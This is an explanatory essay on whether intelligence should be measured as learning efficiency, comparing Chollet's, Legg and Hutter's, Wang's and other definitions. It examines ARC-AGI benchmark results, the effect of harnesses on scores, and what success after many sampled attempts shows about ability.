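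The table is also weaker support than it seems for treating efficiency as part of intelligence, because Block objects to the kind of process, not to the resources it uses. He imagines a place where matter is infinitely divisible, so that all his tapes fit into a space the size of a human head, and he still thinks the machine is unintelligent. He also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. This would take a huge amount of computation, but the amount might not grow exponentially, because a second hour would take about as much as the first. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too.

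A stored table of two-digit products is small, fast and always right, but few people would say that it understands multiplication. Similarly, a system could get full marks on a fixed 500-question exam by looking up memorised answers in a table with 500 entries. This would take almost no computation, so counting computation would make the system look better than one that worked the answers out. New questions would immediately show that it had only memorised the answers.

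## Is intelligence itself a kind of efficiency?

Chollet's kind of efficiency does count against a table of memorised exam answers. He takes into account how much built-in knowledge and practice a system needed before it could do a task, and whoever made the table put every answer in beforehand.

### Why skill may not be enough

Developers can make a system skilled at a test by writing the answers into it, or by training it on so many examples that little on the test is new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that a high score obtained this way is poor evidence of how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

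People reason similarly about one another. Suppose two electricians can both rewire a house, but one learned the trade in a year and the other needed six. A customer with an old house can hire either, but a firm whose equipment changes every year should probably prefer the faster learner.

Another argument is that it is hard to explain how insight differs from exhaustive search without mentioning efficiency. Given unlimited resources, a program that lists every possible answer and checks each one will eventually solve any problem whose answer it can list and recognise, but few people would call it clever. Good problem-solvers differ from it mainly in trying far fewer possibilities. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter leave computing power out of their definition of intelligence, but even they accept, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that solving a problem "in the very long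 run" by trying vast numbers of solutions might not take much intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

To measure efficiency in acquiring skills, Chollet scores a system over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range, with more weight on those that people value.

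Skill is how well the system does on the task once it has finished learning. Chollet defines the other terms using the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough, and treats that program's length as the amount of information in a solution.

- Prior knowledge is the share of that information that the system has before it starts to learn.
- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the system hasn't yet absorbed. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does an exercise that repeats what the system has already learned.
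- Generalisation difficulty is the share that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from the simplest rule that fits its practice examples.

Chollet illustrates the need to generalise with numbers on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is marked "false" and 0.15 is marked "true". The simplest rule that fits is that only positive numbers are true. The test point is −0.1, which is also true, so the rule fails. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly.

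Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test the same idea in practice. Each puzzle includes only a few examples and uses basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes, so that neither people nor machines gain much from specialised knowledge.

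### Two learners with the same score

Suppose Maya and Tom take up the same new kind of puzzle. Each starts with 20% of the information in a good solution. Practice can supply another 30%, and they have to work out the remaining 50% for themselves, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Both eventually solve 90% of new puzzles.

Suppose also that each practice puzzle contains information the learner hasn't yet absorbed, amounting to 3% of the solution. Maya absorbs it at once and needs ten puzzles, while Tom keeps missing it and needs a hundred.

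- Maya: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9
- Tom: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.0) = 0.14

Maya scores more than six times as high as Tom, although nobody who watched them solve puzzles afterwards could tell them apart. If a programmer writes the whole solution into a program, the program may solve every puzzle but still score zero. It had nothing left to work out, so its generalisation difficulty is zero.

The formula has no term for time. If Maya had thought for a month about each puzzle and Tom for a minute, their scores would be the same. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add, but he left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for research. The 2019 formula therefore doesn't lower a program's score for working through millions of possibilities. People who cite Chollet against brute force are often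 objecting to the amount of computation, which his formula doesn't measure.

### What if computation is free?

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that rewards some actions more than others. For each environment, let *V* be the total reward the agent can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's intelligence is then

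Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

added up over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one.

This formula doesn't penalize computation either. It treats the agent as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, however long the choice takes to compute. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, can't run on any computer.

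Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, the definition needn't mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the remarkable machines built with it were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argue that we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

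The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size. It is less convincing as an argument against counting time, because people tend to think that someone who understands an argument in a minute is cleverer than someone who needs a month.

However, Legg and Hutter's measure does reward fast learning. In one of their example environments, the agent can go up or down, and earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The reward is a half in the first round and halves each round after that. An agent that discovers the pattern in time for the third round can collect a quarter of the total from then on, while one that takes until the eleventh can collect only about a thousandth.

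The two formulas are therefore more similar than they look. Both leave out computation and favour a system that learns from little experience. They differ most in how they treat prior knowledge. A system that already knew the best thing to do in every environment would get the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula and zero under Chollet's.

### Working with too little

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, does include limits in his definition. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he describes intelligence as a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources" by adapting through experience. Such a system has to rely on what it has learned so far, without having all the facts or trying every option, and it may answer the same question differently later.

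Wang defines intelligence by the conditions in which a system can work, not by how much it achieves per unit of resources, so halving a program's running time wouldn't by itself make it more intelligent. A pocket calculator doesn't meet his definition, however little power it uses, because it applies fixed procedures and never learns from experience.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Crosby and Shevlin accept much of this but suggest that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people talk about the intelligence of animals or human experts. A system could cope well with every shortage and still achieve little.

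Other definitions count the length of a system's description. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the program and data needed to specify it. Block's lookup table scores close to zero because it needs so much storage. But a short program that multiplies by repeated addition scores well even though it is slow, because the same few lines work for numbers of any length.

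| Definition | Prior knowledge | Practice or data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Lowers the score | Lowers the score | Not counted |
| Legg and Hutter | Not charged for | Slow learners lose reward | Not counted |
| Wang | Must be insufficient | The system must adapt through it | Must be limited |
| Choi | Lengthens the description, which lowers the score | Not charged for directly | Running time not counted |

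Anyone who says intelligence is efficiency has to say which kind, because Chollet's formula and Choi's can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### The o3 test of December 2024

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, became the best-known test of these ideas. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by mirroring it or recolouring one shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

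On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a preview of o3, a model that writes out its working at length before it answers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, published the figures in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model was tested at two settings on 100 puzzles that the foundation had kept off the public internet.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
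|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens (pieces of words) per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle, as first estimated | About $20 | About $3,460 |
| Cost per puzzle, as revised in December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation and solved about 12 more puzzles in every hundred. At the revised prices, each extra puzzle cost roughly $38,000, while ARC Prize had found it could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

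The cost estimates changed because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. On the day of the announcement, Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) noted that the lower setting had cost $6,677 on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, about $17 each, and that the price of the higher setting was undisclosed. Multiplying the lower setting's cost by 172 gave the estimate of $3,460. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model already on sale, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported the result. ARC Prize switched again in December 2025 to the much lower price of o3-pro.

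The model had done the same work throughout. Its 57 million tokens per puzzle didn't change while the estimated cost rose about ninefold and then fell most of the way back. Dollars matter to a buyer, but they are a poor measure of how hard a system worked. (A later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 90.5% for $11.64 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).)

### Was it reasoning or search?

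Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He argued that it wasn't just brute force, because no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to this level. OpenAI hadn't published the method, but he speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which looked promising. But he didn't think o3 had reached human-level general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

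Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that the rule for any ARC puzzle can be built from a small set of basic operations, such as moving, copying or recolouring a shape. A program can try many combinations of these and test each on the example pairs before it submits an answer. They believe that o3 got its high score this way, and that the approach won't carry over to most real problems, where nobody supplies the operations and one can't test a solution in advance.

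The format does suit trial and error. According to ARC Prize, simple enumeration of possible programs had solved up to half of such puzzles years earlier. But o3's figures only partly fit a trial-and-error account of its score. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so nearly all the extra computation went into more samples rather than longer ones. The model solved three-quarters of the puzzles with six samples, so most of its score didn't depend on a thousand. It may still have tried many ideas within each sample, since 56,000 tokens is about the length of a short novel.

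The word "search" also covers very different things. A person who considers two possible rules for a puzzle and rejects one has searched, and so has a program that tests ten million rules in alphabetical order. By 2025 these two kinds of search were harder to separate. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's defining method as a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its program for a single puzzle. The number of candidates such a system tried, and how it chose them, are better evidence of its intelligence than whether its makers call the process reasoning.

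The preview's prior experience also complicates the result, because OpenAI had trained it on about 300 of the public training puzzles, three-quarters of the total. Under Chollet's formula, any relevant information those puzzles supplied would lower the preview's score, but the 57 million tokens would not affect it.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different system from the preview, and OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores as 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, it scored below 3%. The preview's results therefore show what one system could do with a great deal of computation and some relevant training, not what the released model could do.

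### How much language does a child hear?

Chollet's formula does lower a system's score for using more relevant data, and language models need far more text than people do. By common estimates, a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age twelve. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 130,000 times that upper estimate.

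The comparison isn't quite fair to the model. Children also see, touch and move things, and other people respond to what they say. They are born with expectations about objects and other people that evolved over a very long time, which Chollet's formula would count as prior knowledge. The model also learns much that no twelve-year-old knows, including programming languages and a good deal of law and chemistry. Much of its text would be irrelevant to holding a conversation, so the formula wouldn't count it as experience.

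Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that children learn language from much less data than current training methods need, though it isn't evidence that the trained model uses language badly. Someone who wants a French letter translated can check the translation without knowing how many words the human or machine translator learned from.

The comparison also depends on which system counts as the learner. In Chollet's scheme, the training process can be the intelligent system and the finished network its product. But a finished language model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in a prompt, as o3 did with the ARC puzzles, so one could instead treat the trained model as the learner and what it absorbed in training as prior knowledge. The trained model may look like a much faster learner than the training process, though it starts with an enormous amount of knowledge.

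### What about a finished skill?

The simplest reply to Chollet is that capability and intelligence are different things, and he would agree. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he writes that high skill is not high intelligence, and that skill is a property of what the learning process produces. His definition is therefore compatible with saying that o3 could solve ARC puzzles and that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov. It implies only that these results don't by themselves establish how intelligent the systems were.

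Some critics think this leaves too much out of intelligence. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) imagines a language model that reliably answers questions in some field and is then frozen so that it can never learn again. Ng considers the frozen model intelligent in that field. A retired judge who can no longer learn new law but still reasons very well about the old law seems a similar case, and most people would hesitate to call her unintelligent.

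Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that a definition based on learning seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since children learn many things better than adults. Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student takes ten hours to get 90% of questions right and a hundred hours to reach 99%, while another takes twenty hours to reach 90% and forty to reach 99%. The first student is the more efficient learner if the target is 90%, but the second is if the target is 99%.

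Chollet partly answers the objection about crossing curves by requiring any comparison to fix the level of skill in advance. The ranking still depends on the level chosen, but readers know which level that is. The objection about children is harder to answer, although it may simply show that everyday talk about intelligence mixes quick learning with accumulated knowledge. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker takes a similar middle position. He or she doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

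Several recent papers use two scales instead of choosing one. Ng separates what a system can do now from its capacity to adapt when the tasks change, and places Chollet's measure on the second scale. Efficiency then matters to the extent that it helps with either. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) separately measures the range of environments in which a system succeeds and the useful information it gains per unit of energy while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on the second measure but may still succeed in a very wide range of environments.

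In a toy problem described by Djordjevic, an agent receives two bits of information, only one of which determines the right action. One agent learns the rule and another memorises all four combinations, and both are right every time in training. Djordjevic calculates that the rule-learner gains 50% more useful information per unit of energy. When the irrelevant details vary, the rule-learner succeeds in every environment and the memoriser in only 54% of them. The energy figures are theoretical minimums, not measurements, but the example shows why one training score can't replace both scales.

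### Words and evidence

Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence". Chollet uses it for efficient learning, while Legg and Hutter use it for success across many environments. No experiment can show that either definition is mistaken. Chollet accepts that many definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful guide for research. Two people could agree on every fact about o3, including its score, training data and token use, and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

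Other parts depend on evidence. If OpenAI published o3's full working, outsiders could see how many rules it tried for each puzzle and how it chose among them. Researchers could also test Chollet's practical claim that efficient learners cope better with the unexpected. They could take systems with equal scores but different amounts of relevant training, give them an unfamiliar kind of task, and see whether those with less training did better.

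The ARC results provide only half of such a test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that one system's score fell from 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 to 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and another's fell from 77.1% to 26.0%. A high score on the first set was a poor guide to the second, as Chollet would expect. But nobody had measured how efficiently these systems learned in his sense, so the results can't show that efficiency would have predicted the fall better. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, did measure one kind of efficiency directly, by counting the moves a player makes.

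## What happened when a test scored AI by how few moves it needed?

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It uses 135 small video games without instructions, where the first two tests used grid puzzles. A player's score depends on both how far it gets and how many moves it makes.

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the number of moves to stand for several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. A system that quickly works out the rules needs fewer moves than one that tries everything. Counting moves therefore gave ARC Prize a practical way to test Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, and to score people and machines on the same scale.

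### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a square. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, for example, players have to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

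The games contain no words, numbers or familiar conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they were more lenient about opening levels, and in one game random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

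Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The other 110 are private, harder and mostly based on different rules. ARC Prize uses 55 of them for its official scores and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

To find out how well people do, ARC Prize invited nearly 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each candidate game, with one attempt each. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

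### How the score works

For each level, ARC Prize sets a baseline, *h*, from the number of moves that first-time human players needed. If an AI system finishes the level in *a* moves, its score for that level, up to a cap, is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

With a baseline of 10 moves, a system that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Without the squaring, a system that needed twice as many moves as a person would get half the credit, which ARC Prize thought too generous.

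Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so in a five-level game the last level is worth a third of that game's total. The final score is the average over all the games.

Suppose the baseline is 10 moves on every level of a five-level game. An AI system takes 10 moves on the first level and 20 on each of the next two, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.15

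It has finished three of the five levels, but it scores only 15%.

The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. The report gives two versions of it. The text limits a level's score to 115%, as does ARC Prize's scoring documentation. But the report's formula caps *h*/*a* at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can earn up to 1.15², or about 132%.

This discrepancy matters only for systems close to human level. A whole game can never earn more than 100%, so extra credit on one level can only make up for a weaker score on another. If a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game, or 68% more under the formula's cap. With either cap, a perfect score doesn't require a system to match the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human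 Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says it does.

### What the score leaves out

The score counts only moves that affect the game, so between moves a model can reason for an hour, write notes or run programs without losing points. It could even write its own copy of the game, try a million sequences of moves there and then play the shortest one that wins. Those attempts would lower its score only if it made them in the real game. By this measure Deep Blue was very efficient, because only the moves it played would count, not the positions it searched.

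The number of moves is a poor stand-in for computation, since a system can often save moves by computing more. The count also leaves out whatever a system learned beforehand. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays moves people had made and scores 100% on the public games. Because a program can get a perfect score this way without learning anything, the official scores come from private games.

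Keeping the games private doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers can still train a model on huge numbers of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that something like this happened with the first two ARC tests. For instance, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it.

ARC Prize also stops a run when the AI system has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because a full set of runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars. According to the report, this has a negligible effect on scores, since a system that took more than five times as many moves would score less than 4% on that level anyway.

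That is true of the level itself, but a player has to finish one level to reach the next. Suppose a system matches the baseline of 10 moves on the first level of a five-level game, needs 60 moves to work out the rules on the second, and plays the last three as efficiently as a person. Without the limit, it would score 87%. With the limit, its run ends after 50 moves on the second level and it scores 7%, the same as a system that couldn't solve that level in any number of moves.

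### Did "100%" and "below 1%" measure the same thing?

The report lists launch scores of 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. People, by contrast, "can solve 100% of the environments", according to its summary. The Decoder reported that the test's creators saw the low scores as a sign that models were far from human adaptability.

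Critics objected that the two figures measured different things. The human score of 100% meant that at least two people had finished each game, not that a typical person could finish all of them, and it ignored how many moves anyone had used. Each AI score was for a single model and depended heavily on that model's efficiency. Judging AI by the human standard would mean giving ten different models a try at each game and counting the game as solved if any two succeeded.

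The data that ARC Prize released in April support this criticism. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games under the AI scoring rules. The models' launch scores came from the harder private games, so they aren't directly comparable with the human estimate, but the gap between 48% and 0.5% is far too large for the scoring alone to explain.

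ARC Prize defended its method, saying that the squaring was meant to penalise trial and error and the weights to limit how much the easy opening levels counted. It also stressed that its testers were ordinary members of the public, and that its main claim was that untrained people could solve every game.

ARC Prize nevertheless changed the scoring on 14 April. The baseline for each level had been the second-best human player's move count. ARC Prize had noticed that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible count out of reach, so the baseline partly rewarded luck. The new baseline is the median move count among players who finished the level. ARC Prize also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game.

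Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 moves. The change moves the baseline from 12 to 15, so a system that takes 30 moves scores 25% instead of 16%. In practice, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed to finish. On a hard level, the median successful player may be much better than the median person who tried it.

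### A model that lost its train of thought

At launch, ARC Prize gave models only a short prompt and no tools, and refused to use specialised harnesses for its official scores. It argued that scores from a harness designed for these games would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

ARC Prize had already seen how much a harness could change the results. Researchers at Duke University had built one that let a model search its own history of moves by writing code. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that hand-built harnesses don't carry over reliably to new games. But the first result shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game very well if it had a good way to keep track of what had happened.

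In July, OpenAI found a simpler problem in ARC Prize's harness, which was discarding the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With this harness, the model had scored only 7.8% on the official games, although it had beaten much longer commercial ones, including Pokémon FireRed.

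OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it produced only a sixth as many tokens, so it scored about 17 times as many points per token.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested. Still, its changes made the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because the human testers could also remember their plans from one move to the next.

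### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize soon ran a similar comparison itself, testing a new OpenAI model with two harnesses. It published the results in September 2026 as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

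| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Preserving the reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. With the adapter, more reasoning also made the runs cheaper, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves and so made fewer paid requests.

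Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps Astra did more of its thinking in its visible replies when private reasoning was off, and the harness could carry those replies forward.

In the maximum-effort run with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of the cap, the score barely reflects this advantage. A system that uses half as many moves as the baseline on a level scores no higher than one that uses 13% fewer.

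Once the leading models have worked out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers thought that even an AI system able to finish the games would need to explore much more than a person. They say this is still true of brute-force programs. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, for instance, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58%.

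If that pattern holds, counting moves adds less to a count of finished levels than ARC Prize had hoped, at least for the leading models. But ARC Prize says that Astra's results reinforce the case for measuring efficiency. It has a point, because a count of finished levels could not have shown that Astra needed less exploration than people.

Astra may have saved some of those moves through computation that the score doesn't count. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run its own code. For the maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize cautions that human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

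### Was it the harness or the model?

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*) points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that her own publication had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. She also notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

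Her headline goes too far, though. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the standard harness, so the model had clearly improved. Even when OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Astra's score of close to 100% depended on both a better model and a suitable harness.

According to Constantin, OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result still stood in November, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and its successor, GPT-6.2, at 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

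| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, perhaps because it writes more useful notes for itself. That ability matters to anyone whose software doesn't preserve a model's reasoning. But most of the gap between 70.3% and 100% reflects the conditions under which GPT-6.2 Astra works well, and is weak evidence of whether it can learn the games.

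Harding and Sharadin would judge each model under the conditions that suit it best, and by that standard the adapter scores are better evidence of capability. The launch scores probably understated what the older models could do, since Opus 4.6 jumped from 0% to 97.1% on one game. But Opus 4.6 still failed another game, which suggests that the harness wasn't the only problem.

### Few moves, large bills

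Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost about $315 a game, and its highest-scoring run cost about $342. ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost about $35. Astra needed about half as many moves as people but cost nine or ten times as much. The true cost ratio is probably somewhat lower, because people would finish fewer of the harder private games.

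The gap looks much larger if one counts only the energy a person's brain uses. ARC Prize estimates that a brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. The comparison isn't fair, because Astra's price has to cover computer chips and staff as well as power.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost next to the score but doesn't factor it in. Systems that look equally efficient in moves can therefore differ widely in cost. Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, cites research in which two specialised harnesses used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many paid tokens as a third harness with similar scores.

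Some systems play these games much more cheaply than Astra did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that, according to its developer, scored 99% on the public games in July for $400, or $16 a game. This result is weaker evidence of learning, because developers can study the public games in advance.

The competition provides a stricter test, since entrants can't see its games and their programs have to run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. It ran a compressed version of a freely available model, which tested its guesses a few moves at a time and saved confirmed rules in files. Frieder built the system specifically for ARC's tests, so some of the saving came from human work done beforehand.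 Astra used fewer moves, but Frieder's system would have cost far less to run.

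## Does success after many attempts show ability?

Many AI results come from systems that are allowed many attempts. A developer may run a model hundreds of times on one programming problem and keep the attempt that passes the tests, or run it on thousands of open mathematical problems and publish the ones it solves. The published answer may be correct, but it is less clear how capable the system is, because even a very poor method eventually succeeds if repeated often enough.

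### One success in many tries

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and its tries are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system that succeeds on 1% of its tries looks useless if it gets only one try, but with 250 tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%.

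Repetition helps a blind guesser too, but much less. If the answer is a four-digit number and the guesser picks one of the 10,000 possibilities at random each time, it has less than a 3% chance of finding the answer in 250 tries. On a test of 100 such problems, the system would solve about 92 and the guesser two or three, so luck doesn't explain the system's results, even though the system is weak.

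A single try at each problem would hardly show this, because the system would get about one answer right in the whole test, and 37% of the time it would get none. Many tries can therefore reveal a weak skill that one try would miss. Too many tries hide it again, because the guesser would solve 95 of the 100 problems after 30,000 tries at each.

The chance baseline also depends on the kind of answer. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 99.9% of the time, so success within ten tries is no evidence of ability. Random typing has virtually no chance of producing a 1,000-character proof, so chance can't explain even one correct proof of that length in a thousand attempts. A more demanding baseline would be a simple program that tries standard techniques in turn, since a model that does no better than that has shown little skill in choosing among them.

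### When more tries stop helping

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling a well-known method. In its experiments, an openly available model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. The faults must have differed a great deal, with some easy for the model and others nearly impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) therefore applies the formula to each problem separately and averages the results. For example, two models may each average 50% on a single try at a pair of problems. A model with an even chance on each problem will almost certainly solve both within ten tries, while a model that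 always solves the first and never the second will still score 50% after a million.

Results on very hard mathematics lie between these extremes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run, including four that it solved both times, so the two runs together solved eight. Using a later model added more than repeating the run had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the problems in one run, while all earlier runs of all earlier models had together solved 13.

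### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, and both sides cite results from letting models try each problem many times.

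As Wang and colleagues describe the dispute, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did better than the original models when given a few tries but worse when given many, and took this as a sign that training had narrowed what a model would try. Others found that trained models also did better with many tries, and concluded that training had added something.

Two invented problems can reproduce the first pattern. Before training, a model solves one on 60% of tries and the other on 2%. After training, it solves them on 95% and 0.1% of tries. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 31% to about 48%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 200 tries falls from 99% to 59%, because it now usually fails the harder problem even with that many tries.

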